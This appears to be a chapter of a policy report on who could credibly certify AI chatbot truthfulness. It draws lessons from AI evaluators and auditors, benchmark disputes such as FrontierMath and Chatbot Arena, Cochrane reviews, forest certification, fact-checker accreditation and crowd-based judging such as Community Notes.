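A truthfulness certifier could do with less access than the safety agreements give evaluators. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model come too late, since a dangerous model might do harm inside the company before its release. A false answer about pension rules harms nobody until a customer reads it, so a truthfulness certifier can wait for the finished product. Access to years of internal messages would also add little.

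In other respects, a certifier would need more than any of these agreements provides, including logs of real use and repeat tests after each update. It would also need far more labour. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic took about half a person-year of work, while expert ratings for a single system would take about three person-years under the budget assumptions used earlier.

Copying OpenAI's approval of individual assessors would be dangerous in a truthfulness scheme. A developer can reasonably screen people who will work in its office for security, but if it could reject particular historians or doctors, it would have some control over which answers counted as correct. The certifier could avoid this conflict by sending only a few engineers to run the system. The experts would work elsewhere and rate answers without knowing which company's model had produced them, so the developer would have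 no reason to vet the experts.

Giving developers time to fix problems before publication makes sense for security holes, which attackers could exploit. If a certifier did the same for false answers, a developer could patch the particular questions its model had failed and then present the repaired model as the one to judge. A certifier that allows repairs should retest the model on new questions and publish both scores.

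### Auditors with assurance levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out the most detailed plan for private evaluators. Outside auditors, both nonprofit and commercial, would have deep and secure access to non-public information. They would use it to verify leading developers' safety and security claims and compare the developers' practices with relevant standards. The audits would cover whole companies, including their computing hardware and how they make decisions. Everyday falsehood is a small part of the plan, but the paper includes false medical information among the failures developers need to prevent.

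Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which state how much confidence a reader should place in an audit. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At higher levels, the auditor relies less on the company's word and examines the company as a whole. At the top level, the auditor can rule out any significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues regard the first level as the best of current practice and recommend it as a baseline, and they recommend the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible.

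A truthfulness certificate could usefully carry a similar grade, because a score from the developer's own logs deserves less trust than a score from questions the certifier wrote and asked itself. A certifier could already rule out one important deception, in which a developer gives the tester a more careful version of the product than its customers get. The certifier would ask both versions the same kind of questions, using anonymous accounts to reach the public one. With 5,000 statements from each, an error rate of 1 percent in the test version and 2 percent in the public version would differ by about four times the standard error, which is too much to attribute to chance.

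Their rules on independence are stricter than anything in the 2026 agreements:

- Auditors must disclose their financial relationships with developers.
- Standard terms of engagement should stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor.
- Staff who move between the industry and auditing, in either direction, should wait out a cooling-off period.
- Auditors should choose their own measures, and companies may correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions.

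They also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. They would create an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of American listed companies. It could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have final approval over its standards.

Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that would gain from such a system, including METR, Apollo, Transluce and the insurer AIUC. This is a reason to discount their support for more auditing, but there is little reason to discount their proposed rules on disclosure and cooling-off periods, which would bind their own employers.

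Evaluators have begun to adopt rules for themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum publishes AEF-1, a standard on minimum operating conditions for evaluations, which Transluce will use to document how it worked at OpenAI. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain its limits in public, or "meta-transparency", as an essential part of the agreement. METR promises to disclose any conflict of interest that it cannot remove. These rules help readers judge how far to trust a result, but disclosure does not remove an evaluator's dependence on a developer.

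### The FrontierMath dispute

Even a respected nonprofit can fail to disclose its funding promptly. In November 2024 the research group Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that dozens of mathematicians had written to test AI. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about 25 percent of them, while earlier models had solved no more than about 2 percent. Epoch did not disclose that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark until after this announcement.

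OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions. Epoch said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on them, and no evidence has emerged that it did. But many of the mathematicians had not known who was paying, and some might have refused to contribute if they had. In January 2025 Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, admitted that not telling them was a mistake. Epoch's contract had barred it from naming OpenAI until around the time of o3's launch, and he said Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to be open.

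Epoch repaired some of the damage. It acknowledged the funding in its paper, promised contributors clearer information and held back a set of problems whose solutions OpenAI could not see. When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, the model scored about 10 percent. Differences in the model version, computing budget and problem set could explain the gap, so the lower score doesn't prove that OpenAI cheated. But readers had good reason to wonder whether it had, and a certifier needs to avoid raising such doubts.

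The funding clause was the part of the arrangement that would be worst for a truthfulness certifier. A certifier should refuse any contract that hides a funder, print its funders' names on the certificate, and never let a company it tests own the questions. A benchmark can recover from a late disclosure by publishing a correction, but a correction would be less useful to a hospital that had already bought a system because of its certificate.

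### Artificial Analysis and the rate of guessing

Artificial Analysis avoids most of the problems with access because it tests models after release. Its founders have described a "mystery shopper" policy, under which staff open accounts that a developer cannot trace to the firm, so that the developer cannot serve it a special version. The firm sells research subscriptions to businesses and private testing to AI companies. It says that nobody pays to appear in its public rankings, but some of the companies it ranks are its customers.

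Its AA-Omniscience test is closer to the negligence standard than most benchmarks. At its launch in November 2025, it had 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. Models answer from memory and can say they don't know. The firm calculates its "hallucination rate" by taking the questions a model failed to answer correctly and finding the share it answered wrongly instead of saying it didn't know.

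In November 2026 Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 59 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. In late October the rates were 50 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort, and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon. The rates vary greatly among leading products, and no government body publishes anything similar.

A model with a lower hallucination rate can still give more false answers. Suppose one model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, gets 10 wrong and declines 10. Its hallucination rate is 50 percent, because it gave wrong answers to half of the 20 questions it did not answer correctly. A second model answers 40 correctly, gets 12 wrong and declines 48. Its rate is only 20 percent, although it gave two more wrong answers than the first. A certificate would have to give both the hallucination rate and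 the share of all answers that were false. It would also have to name the effort setting, and the test would have to allow web search.

Even so, a small private firm has produced regular, comparable figures on a central part of truthfulness without a statute or a developer's permission. It did so by choosing questions with short, settled answers, and a body that rates contested claims has a harder task.

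### NewsGuard and the FTC

Two journalists founded NewsGuard in 2018. It scores news sites out of 100 on nine criteria. The most heavily weighted, worth 22 points, is whether a site avoids repeatedly publishing false content. Others cover corrections, headlines, the separation of news from opinion, and disclosure of ownership. NewsGuard's journalists contact a site for comment before they criticise it. Publishers don't pay for their ratings. NewsGuard earns its money by licensing its data to technology companies, advertisers and others, and it has also held a US Defense Department contract worth about $750,000.

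NewsGuard also tests chatbots. In August 2025 it put ten false news claims to ten leading chatbots, presenting each claim as an innocent question, as a leading question, and as a request from someone trying to spread it. The chatbots repeated the false claims 35 percent of the time, up from 18 percent a year earlier, largely because they had stopped declining to answer. The best performer, Anthropic's Claude, repeated them in 3 of its 30 answers. With so few answers, its true rate could have been anywhere from about 2 to 27 percent, so the audit was much better at detecting a general problem than at ranking products.

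Many conservatives accuse NewsGuard of bias against right-wing outlets, which it denies, pointing to high scores for some of them. In 2025 the FTC, which has since proposed a policy on AI accuracy, took up the dispute and demanded documents from NewsGuard in an inquiry into advertising boycotts. The FTC also approved a merger of the advertising groups Omnicom and Interpublic, on condition that the merged company not direct advertising based on publishers' political views. After a request from Newsmax, a conservative broadcaster with a low NewsGuard score, the FTC widened the condition to cover ratings of journalistic standards. This made it hard for the merged company, one of the world's largest buyers of advertising, to use NewsGuard. In February 2026 NewsGuard sued the FTC, arguing that the agency was punishing it for its opinions in violation of the First Amendment.

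Private ownership gave NewsGuard some protection, because the president could not dismiss its editors and the company could sue the government. But the FTC could put pressure on the customers who paid for the ratings without touching the ratings themselves. A truthfulness certifier that relied on a few big insurers or federal purchasing offices for its income or influence would be vulnerable to the same pressure. One with thousands of small subscribers would be harder to cut off from its income, though it would take longer to build.

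## Academic consortia

An academic consortium is a group of universities that share a task too large for any one of them. Universities employ specialists in almost every subject that people ask chatbots about, including the historians and tax lawyers whom AI safety institutes lack. Academics usually publish their methods, so outsiders can find their mistakes, and they have no chatbot to sell. Unlike NewsGuard, which depends on subscribers, a consortium would depend on grants. Nobody could ruin it by frightening its customers, but governments could stop funding it.

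### Panels, an office and a board

No group of universities appears to certify AI truthfulness, but one plausibly could. Panels of academics, one per subject, would write the questions, agree on the answers and grade the models' responses. A central office would employ the engineers and run the tests. A board whose members sat on no panel would grant or refuse the certificate.

Suppose the pharmacology panel is writing a question about the largest safe dose of paracetamol for a child. Two members write reference answers separately and cite their sources, and a third settles any disagreement. The panel dates the answer because the negligence standard depends on what information was available to a system at the time. The office puts the question to the model among thousands of others, removes anything that identifies the developer, and sends the response to three graders. The board then compares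 the overall error rate with the pass mark. Bogen (2025), in *Assessing AI*, recommends that evaluators decide which results would concern them before they run a test. A board that set its pass mark afterwards could choose it knowing who would fail.

On the assumptions used earlier, rating one system would take experts about 100 hours in each of 50 fields. Rating 40 systems a year would take 4,000 hours per field, or one working week from each of 100 academics, for a total of 5,000 academics across all fields. Universities promote people for publishing research and winning grants, not for rating AI systems, so the consortium would probably have to pay academics well or rely heavily on doctoral students.

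### How Cochrane judges medical claims

The closest working model is Cochrane, an international network of researchers that has reviewed medical evidence since 1993. Its authors first register a title and publish a protocol, a plan for answering the question. They then decide which studies are eligible, extract the data, assess each study's risk of bias and rate their certainty from very low to high on the GRADE scale. Peer reviewers and editors check the work before publication. Three pairs of authors independently extracted the data for *Physical interventions to interrupt or reduce the spread of respiratory viruses* (2020), which covered masks and handwashing.

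A truthfulness panel could borrow most of this. If its members agreed in advance which sources would settle a question, they couldn't pick sources to suit an answer they had already seen. Graders could also use certainty ratings to decide on which questions to penalise overconfidence.

Cochrane's rules on money are stricter than those of most medical journals. *Cochrane Conflict of Interest Policy for Cochrane Library Content* (Macbeth, Webster and colleagues, 2020) bars any company with a financial interest in a topic from funding a review of it. Nobody who has worked for such a company in the 36 months before a review begins can be an author. People with lesser ties, such as speaker fees, may take part, but at least two-thirds of the authors, including the first and last named, must have no such ties. A researcher who helped run a trial can't assess its quality or decide whether the review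 should include it. Cochrane kept these rules when it rewrote the policy in 2025.

Applied to AI, the rules would exclude very few historians but many computer scientists. They also don't count money that a company pays to an author's employer as a conflict unless the author controls it, so a historian whose university had received a large gift from Google would count as independent. This exemption seems acceptable for one grader among three, but not for the university that hosts the central office.

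Cochrane hasn't always enforced its policies well. Pacheco, Latorraca and colleagues (2022) examined 260 reviews and found that 133 had an author who also belonged to the editorial group responsible for the review. Cochrane allowed this if the authors declared it and confirmed they had stayed out of the editing, but they did so properly in only five cases. A truthfulness board would need staff to check declarations.

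### Masks and exercise

Even a careful review can mislead people. When Cochrane updated its review of masks in 2023, the trials "did not show a clear reduction" in respiratory infections from medical masks, according to Science Feedback, a fact-checking organisation. Many websites and social media users took this to mean masks don't work. One of the review's authors said much the same in an interview, and Cochrane's editor-in-chief then called that reading inaccurate and apologised for unclear wording in the summary. A trial can fail to show a benefit because too few people wore their masks. A panel would therefore have to word its reference answers so that graders could tell "no clear benefit" from "no benefit".

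The dispute over exercise for ME/CFS (chronic fatigue syndrome) has lasted longer. A 2019 Cochrane review favoured exercise therapy, despite questions about the quality of the evidence and the experiences of patients. The Sick Times (2025) reported that Cochrane acknowledged problems with the review and promised a complete update, which it abandoned in December 2024. More than 15,000 people have signed a petition to withdraw the review.

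Britain's official treatment guideline stopped recommending graded exercise in 2021. If a truthfulness panel had used the Cochrane review as its answer key, it would have failed a chatbot for following the British guideline. Panels need a quick way to mark their answers as disputed, because replacing an answer can take years.

### When the grants ended

According to Cochrane, its British review groups learned in August 2021 that the Department of Health and Social Care would end all their funding in March 2023. The money had come through the National Institute for Health and Care Research. A 2023 *Nature* article, quoted on the patients' forum thread *News from Cochrane*, reported that 19 of Cochrane's 52 review groups had closed. Cochrane UK, the network's first centre, announced that it would close a year after the review groups did, in a notice that Dolphin posted to the same thread.

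Cochrane survived by setting up a central editorial service and, as Cochrane's *Trustees' Report for the Year Ended 31st December 2023* (2023) describes, seven groups that each cover a broad topic. It could reorganise partly because one government paid for only some of its work. A truthfulness consortium with all its panels in one country might not be able to recover this way. The British groups also had 19 months' notice, which is more than a government angry about an answer on immigration would probably give.

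### Stanford's open benchmark

Academics have tested AI systems for years. In 2022, Stanford researchers released HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), which compared 30 models on 42 kinds of task. They scored accuracy and six other qualities, including whether a model's confidence matched how often it was right. One of the tests, TruthfulQA, contains questions about popular misconceptions, so a model that repeats them will score badly.

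The Stanford team published its prompts and the models' answers, so anyone could check a score, but developers could also train on the questions. The first round cost about $38,000 in fees to commercial developers and used some 19,500 hours on specialised processors. The work continued because new models kept arriving and old tests became too easy. The team released a lighter version in late 2023 and another set of tests in 2025. Each change kept the benchmark useful, but buyers couldn't compare scores from different versions.

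### A student project worth $1.7 billion

Another university project, Chatbot Arena (later LMArena and now Arena), began at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023 and grew much faster. A visitor types a prompt, receives answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley-Terry model turns the votes into scores, so that a model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64 percent of their contests. The votes measure which answers people like, and a visitor who doesn't know the correct answer may prefer one that is confident but wrong.

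In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) investigated whether developers could game the ranking, using combined records of about 2 million contests that covered 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. Developers could test variants privately, see how each one did, and publish only the best score. The researchers found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants in the month before it released Llama 4, and that Google had tested 10 between January and March 2025. They found no private tests by academic laboratories.

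This inflates scores because each one is an estimate from a limited number of votes. A developer that picks the highest of many scores tends to pick a model that was lucky as well as good. To test the effect, Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Singh and colleagues also simulated the practice, but they report the gain inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another.

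Arena replied that it had published its testing policy in March 2024 and that any developer could test as many variants as its capacity allowed. It said the simulated gains depended on how much the researchers assumed the variants would differ. By its own analysis, a developer that tested 50 variants would gain about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and the gain would shrink to nothing as new votes came in. It also pointed out that the two scores for the identical model were within each other's margins of error.

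That last point is correct, but developers can exploit this kind of random error by publishing selectively. Each of the two scores had a margin of error of about 21 points either way. If a developer entered 27 identical models with that margin, the luckiest would score about 20 points too high on average. This is roughly consistent with Arena's lower figure, which assumes more votes. A model with a 20-point lead would win only about 53 percent of contests, so users would hardly notice the difference, but the lead could move the model up several places. The larger simulated gains require variants that differ in quality, and a developer does nothing wrong by finding and releasing its best variant.

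Meta's case was worse because it entered a different version of the model from the one it released. Willison (2025) quotes Arena as saying Meta should have made clear that it had customised the model to please human voters.

Private retries would distort a truthfulness test too. Suppose a developer submitted 27 variants that all had a true error rate of 1 percent, and the certifier tested each on 5,000 statements. The luckiest would show an error rate of about 0.7 percent. Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every score and limit the number of private variants, perhaps to three at a time. Under its April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena still allows several private variants and gives the results only to the developer, but it marks a model's public score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive, which largely removes the luck. A truthfulness certifier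 should state the number of attempts on the certificate and, as with a repaired model, retest the best-scoring variant on new questions.

The founders turned Arena into a company in April 2025. LMArena said that some of them had recently graduated and wanted to keep working on it, and that a company would give them more resources. They promised to keep the ranking neutral. By June 2026 the company was earning money at a rate of $100 million a year, mostly by selling detailed evaluations to AI developers and other businesses, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). That is far more than a university grant would provide, but Arena's customers now include the companies it ranks.

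### How independent universities are

The University of California also has a financial interest in Arena. Roof and Drew reported in *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round* that the university's investment arm co-led the round. They list OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft among Arena's customers. A university that sells no chatbot may therefore still profit when chatbot makers are satisfied.

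HELM has links to developers too. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) describes a 2024 workshop at which an OpenAI manager cited the company's collaboration with the HELM team as an example of independent research. Such collaboration is normal in computer science, where companies have most of the computing power and many of the best-paid jobs. A truthfulness consortium needs such collaboration less and could refuse donated computing power.

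Even Arena's critics had a stake in the ranking. *The Leaderboard Illusion* has 13 authors, and eight of them, including the first and last named, worked for Cohere, an AI developer whose models compete on the leaderboard. Cochrane's rules would have barred all eight. They disclosed the connection, and Arena didn't deny that the private tests took place, so there is little reason to doubt the central finding. But they noticed the problem because they had submitted models themselves, so a rule barring everyone with a stake would also have excluded the people with the experience to find it.

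### Speed, secrecy, lawsuits and politics

Cochrane is far too slow to keep up with AI developers, which release new models every few weeks. *Lifecycles of Cochrane Systematic Reviews (2003–2024)* covers 8,137 protocols, of which about 72 percent led to a full review after a median of 25.7 months. Most questions in a truthfulness test wouldn't need a full review, though. A pharmacist, for example, can look up a dose in minutes. Twenty academics could grade one field in a week if each gave five hours, but they would have to do it forty times a year, including in August and during exams.

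A consortium would struggle to keep its test questions secret, because academics are used to sharing their data and thousands of graders would see some part of the test. The central office could limit leaks by showing each panel only the questions in its own subject. If 50 panels held equal shares of the questions and one leaked its whole share, the certifier would lose 2 percent of its questions.

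Universities would also worry about lawsuits. Cochrane gives opinions on treatments but doesn't decide which drugs go on sale, whereas a developer might lose a large contract if a board refused it a certificate. Deborah Raji, an AI auditor and researcher, told the 2024 workshop that auditors lack protection against retaliation, and many speakers wanted new legal protections for outside evaluators. Without such protections, a university's lawyers would probably insist on someone else signing the certificate.

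Academics who study falsehood have already come under political pressure. Stanford cut back its Internet Observatory in 2024 after lawsuits and congressional demands over its work on election rumours. In April 2025 the US National Science Foundation began cancelling grants for research on misinformation. A panel that graded chatbots on elections or vaccines would be at least as exposed to such pressure. Universities in several countries could share the grading of those subjects, so that no single government could close the panel.

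### Answer keys and audits

Universities are best suited to writing reference answers, since they have the specialists and most of the work can take months without delaying a model's release. They could also supply many of the graders, if the certifier paid them and didn't rely on the same few people every week.

They would also be well suited to auditing the certifier's methods. *The Leaderboard Illusion* took months of work on other people's data, and researchers gain professionally from finding this kind of mistake. A certifier could help by giving university teams its retired questions, the graders' individual marks and a record of every attempt a developer made.

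Testing new models every week and guarding the live questions require permanent staff and tight security, so another institution should do those jobs, although a university could hold the backup copy of the questions. The body that signs certificates must also be able to afford being sued. Dividing the work this way would also protect the scheme from funding cuts. If the pharmacology panel lost its grant, the certifier could keep using the panel's dated answers while it looked for another panel.

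## Multistakeholder bodies and public panels

A panel of professors may grade a chatbot's answers on vaccines very well and still not convince people who distrust universities. A multistakeholder body tries to address this by giving opposed groups fixed shares of the vote, so that no group can write the rules alone. People who distrust AI developers, campaigners or academics can then see that their own side could have blocked the rules. A public panel goes further by asking ordinary people to do some of the judging. The evidence on both comes from forestry, fact-checking and social media.

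### Three chambers for forests

The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) sets standards for well-managed forests, and companies put its logo on timber and paper that meet them. A coalition of environmental groups founded it in 1993, after governments had failed to act together on deforestation. Robinson (2025), in *FSC General Assembly 2025*, puts the certified area at over 160 million hectares.

The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) has more than 1,000 members, each of whom joins an environmental, social or economic chamber. According to FSC's *Governance*, each chamber holds a third of the vote, split equally between members from the global North and South. Within each half, organisations have 90 percent of the vote and individuals have 10 percent. Northern timber companies and other northern businesses therefore hold 15 percent of the total vote between them, however many join.

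The rule for passing a motion matters more than these shares. FSC's *Voting* requires consensus between the three chambers, so in practice each chamber has a veto.

The FSC leaves forest inspections to independent firms, which assess companies and issue the certificates, as FSC's *Certification Bodies* explains. Another organisation, Assurance Services International (ASI), accredits those firms and checks their work. In December 2024 ASI suspended one of them after finding evidence of "ghost audits", according to FSC (2026).

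ASI is not wholly independent of the FSC. The FSC owns ASI's North American sister company, although a separate committee makes accreditation decisions there, according to ASI's *Governance*. FSC members voted in 2022 for formal rules on the relationship with ASI, but work on them began only in December 2025.

### Are certified forests any better?

For *FSC-certified forest management benefits large mammals compared to non-FSC* (2024), Zwerts, Sterck and colleagues placed cameras in seven certified and seven comparable uncertified logging concessions in Gabon and the Republic of Congo. The cameras took nearly 1.3 million photographs. Mammals appeared 1.5 times as often in the certified concessions, and those weighing over 100 kilograms appeared 2.7 times as often. But companies choose whether to seek certification, and those that already protected wildlife would pass more easily, so certification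 may not have caused the whole difference.

Broader studies are less encouraging. *Does forest management certification halt forest loss at country level?* (Dröge, Depoorter and colleagues) compared more than 113 countries between 2005 and 2019 and found no significant link between certification and forest loss. The FSC covers only about 5 percent of the world's forests, so national figures could easily miss a local benefit. *FSC forest certification effects on biodiversity* (Matias, Cagnacci and Rosalino, 2024) pooled earlier studies and found a neutral overall effect on species' abundance. A systematic review, *Effectiveness and economic viability of forest certification*, found only 11 studies of deforestation. Roughly half reported a benefit, and the rest reported no effect.

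None of this isolates the effect of shared voting. The closest test is a comparison with the FSC's main rival, PEFC, which European forestry associations founded in 1999 as a more industry-friendly alternative. If the three chambers produce a stricter certificate, FSC forests should do better. Dröge and colleagues expected that result but found no significant effect for either scheme. They also review an older study of 87 countries, which linked FSC certification to less deforestation but found no such link for PEFC. The evidence leans toward three chambers over an industry scheme, but it is thin.

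### What a veto does

Campaigners argue that industry still gets its way inside the FSC. Earthsight's *Key changes blocked by industry at “make or break” FSC meeting* analysed votes at the 2022 assembly. A motion for compulsory tracing of timber, meant to stop companies passing off uncertified wood as certified, won 74 percent of the total vote but failed because the economic chamber voted 54 to 46 against it. Another motion would have required any firm advertising a supply-chain certificate to actually handle some certified wood. It won 69 percent overall, but the economic chamber blocked it too.

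But the other two chambers also used their vetoes. They stopped a proposal that 73 percent of industry members backed and that, according to Earthsight, would have let the FSC expel members who had signed a critical open letter. And 90 percent of the environmental chamber voted for the change that campaigners hated most, which opened certification to plantations that had replaced natural forest between 1994 and 2020. Earthsight's figures show that industry could block reforms, but not that it could pass any proposal it wanted.

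Tracing came up again in 2025, when the retailer Kingfisher proposed a roadmap for a digital system in which sellers would record each sale of certified material and buyers would confirm it, according to Robinson, who runs a certification firm. The motion passed, with a target date of 2030. FSC's *Motions Outcomes* (2025) includes a proposal to strengthen the oversight of auditors, but the list of successful motions that FSC (2025) published does not.

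A veto keeps existing rules in place, which would be a serious problem for a negligence standard that has to rise as AI systems improve. A chamber of developers could hold the pass mark at its 2026 level indefinitely by voting no every year. The remedy is to have the pass mark rise automatically with the performance of the best systems unless every chamber agrees to stop it.

Choosing chambers would be harder than in forestry. Developers, users and subject experts are the obvious three, but they would not represent political parties, and people also disagree about truth along party lines. A body could require political balance within each chamber, but somebody would then have to decide who counts as, for example, a conservative. Developers might also fund friendly user groups. The FSC was still addressing chamber membership after more than thirty years, when it passed a motion in 2025 on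 the criteria for assigning new members to chambers.

The chambers should vote on the pass mark, the fields covered and how the body picks its experts, but never on which answers are correct. Political balance would not make a vote more reliable on a factual question such as a child's maximum dose of paracetamol.

### Fact-checkers who certify fact-checkers

The International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN) certifies about 180 fact-checking organisations. It is a unit of the Poynter Institute, a nonprofit journalism school in Florida. IFCN's *The commitments of the Code of Principles* sets out 31 criteria under five headings: non-partisanship, sources, funding, methods and corrections. An organisation cannot join if a state, party or politician controls its editorial work.

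An applicant submits its evidence, an outside assessor checks it against the criteria and recommends a decision, and an advisory board then votes. IFCN's *Advisory Board* lists 15 seats for people from certified organisations and up to four for independent members, who have no vote on applications. Fact-checkers therefore decide who else may join. They know the work well, but they are also judging colleagues who compete with them for grants. If a truthfulness certifier copied this rule, AI developers would vote on one another's certificates.

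The process is cheap but not especially fast. An older version of the IFCN's instructions lists the assessor's fee as $350, while expert ratings for a single AI system would cost more than 800 times as much on the assumptions used earlier. *As threats grow, fact-checkers double down on standards, IFCN report finds* reports that the average review takes about six months, down from as long as ten.

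The fee can be so low because assessors do not recheck the facts. Susca (2018) assessed an Irish fact-checking site in *The Journal.ie*. The site had submitted ten fact checks of its own choosing, and she found it fully compliant on almost everything. Her one reservation was that some articles she had picked at random did not link to their writers' biographies. The site also reported that it had once reached a wrong verdict on school admissions because it had not read a government report closely enough. This counted in the site's favour under the code because it had corrected the mistake openly.

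The IFCN checks procedure, but this has not kept it out of political arguments, since people who can't dispute its criteria can still object to whoever applies them. The Dispatch's *Is a Trump Critic ‘In Charge’* examined a complaint about the politics of one assessor and explained that assessors only make recommendations, which the board then votes on.

### What happened when Meta left

Much of the commercial value of the IFCN's badge came from Meta, which hired fact-checkers for Facebook from among the certified organisations. Duke Reporters' Lab's *2025 census* (2025) counted nearly 160 projects in Meta's programme in early 2025, about a third of all active fact-checking projects worldwide. That January, Meta announced that it would end the programme in the United States.

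IFCN's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026) recorded the effects in a survey of 141 certified organisations. Meta's average share of their revenue fell from 45.5 percent in 2024 to 34.3 percent in 2025, although the programme continued in other countries. About 38 percent of the organisations cut full-time staff, and 76 percent called themselves financially vulnerable or in crisis. The end of American foreign aid for media also contributed to these problems. Ryan's *2026 census* (2026) counted 10 new fact-checking projects in 2025 and more than 30 that stopped. The total had fallen only to 437 by June 2026, so most projects have survived.

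The IFCN itself has taken money from Meta, Google, the US State Department and several foundations, according to its *International Fact-Checking Network Transparency Statement*. Its code requires independent fact-checkers to name every source that provides at least 5 percent of their revenue. That rule did not help with Meta, because fact-checkers' dependence on the company was widely known and they still had no replacement funding ready.

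### Certifying the newsroom instead of the news

The press-freedom group Reporters Without Borders runs a similar scheme for newsrooms, the Journalism Trust Initiative, under a standard published in 2019. A newsroom answers a long questionnaire on topics such as its ownership, sourcing and corrections, and publishes its answers. It can then have an outside auditor check those answers, but the auditor does not judge whether individual articles are true.

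Auditing a newsroom's procedures rather than its claims avoids the worst arguments. Two people who disagree bitterly about immigration can agree on whether a newspaper has a corrections page. An auditor who never rules on a claim also gives politicians less to attack than NewsGuard, whose scores depend partly on whether a site publishes falsehoods. But a newsroom can follow every procedure and still be wrong, and neither the initiative nor the IFCN measures how often that happens.

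The gap is wider for AI. An editor usually reads an article before it appears, so good procedures may catch its errors, but nobody reads a chatbot's answer before the user does. A process certificate could still require a developer to publish its error rates, answer complaints by a deadline and keep a public record of serious mistakes. Certifying processes would be much cheaper than testing thousands of answers and could start sooner. The certificate's name should not include the word "truthful", though, because buyers would assume that somebody had checked the answers.

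### Whom people trust to judge

Certifying truthfulness requires someone to judge the AI's answers. To find out whom Americans would accept as judges of online content, Cameron Martel and colleagues showed a nationally representative sample of 3,000 people descriptions of panels that would decide whether content was harmfully misleading. The panels were made up of experts or laypeople, and they varied in size, in the knowledge required of members and in whether members discussed the content. For comparison, some participants read about a computer algorithm instead.

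Participants considered expert panels more legitimate than basic lay panels or the algorithm. Republicans trusted experts less than Democrats did, but still preferred them to a basic lay panel. Participants saw lay panels as more legitimate when the panels were larger, politically balanced or representative of the country, when members had to show some knowledge, and when members talked before deciding. They considered the best lay panels about as legitimate as the expert panels.

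An earlier experiment, *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (2022), showed American Facebook users decisions about posts and varied who had supposedly made them. Participants strongly preferred expert panels to juries of users, although the researchers had expected juries to seem more legitimate because they are more democratic. Thirty percent worried that jurors would impose their own views, and 26 percent that nobody would vet the jurors properly. But participants' opinion of a decision depended more on whether they agreed with it than on who had made it.

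That last finding limits what any voting system can achieve. People who dislike a verdict will tend to find fault with whoever gave it, however carefully the body balanced its seats. A certifier has one advantage over a social media moderator, because it publishes an error rate over thousands of answers and most users will never see the individual verdicts they would dislike, although opponents would still look for them.

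Experts also have public support. In a Gallup survey from spring 2025, 72 percent of Americans wanted independent experts to test AI for safety, a larger share than wanted the government or the companies to do it. But the question was about safety rather than truthfulness, and respondents could each imagine their own independent experts, while a real certifier would have to name them.

### How accurate crowds are

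Lay panels need to be accurate as well as trusted. Jennifer Allen and colleagues (2021) took 207 news articles that Facebook's algorithms had flagged for checking. Three professional fact-checkers researched each article, while 1,128 Americans recruited online rated the articles after reading only the headline and first sentence. The average rating of a small, politically balanced crowd matched the fact-checkers' average about as well as the fact-checkers' ratings matched one another.

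A later study describes that result a little less generously, as approaching the performance of a single journalist without matching it. This study, *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments* (2021), gave lay raters progressively more to work with:

| What the lay raters did | How well a lay panel could do |
| --- | --- |
| Read the whole article | Better than one journalist, but not two |
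| Also examined links to evidence | Better than two journalists, but not three |
| Searched for their own evidence | Better than three journalists |

Doing research also made the raters less partisan. However, the study measured success by agreement with other journalists, so a crowd that shared those journalists' mistakes would have scored well. News stories are also easier for laypeople to judge than much of what people ask chatbots. Twenty members of the public with a search engine might be able to check a rumour about a senator, but they would be a poor choice to judge claims about a drug interaction or a tax treaty.

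Lay panels are better suited to judging what an answer conveys. A doctor can tell whether each sentence about a treatment is correct, but may not notice that an ordinary reader would believe something false after reading it. A balanced lay panel could read the answer and state what they took from it, and the doctor could then check whether that was true. The panel would not have to judge medical claims, and the process would catch some accurate but misleading answers that a fixed answer key misses.

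### Agreement across the divide

Community Notes, on the social network X, turns lay judgment into a working system. It began as Birdwatch in 2021. Users write short notes correcting or explaining posts, and other users rate whether each note is helpful. A simple majority would favour whichever political camp had more raters, so X uses a statistical model instead. The model predicts each rating from four things added together:

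- an overall average
- how generous the rater usually is
- how helpful the note is to people in general
- how well the note's slant matches the rater's outlook

The model estimates raters' outlooks from their past ratings rather than from self-reported politics. A note appears publicly only if its general helpfulness score is high enough.

As a simplified example, suppose 90 of a note's 100 raters lean left and 10 lean right. If 95 percent of the left-leaning raters and 10 percent of the right-leaning raters find the note helpful, its raw approval is about 87 percent. The model would attribute much of that approval to shared outlook and score the note closer to the average of the two camps, about 53 percent. A note that 80 percent of each camp found helpful would score much higher.

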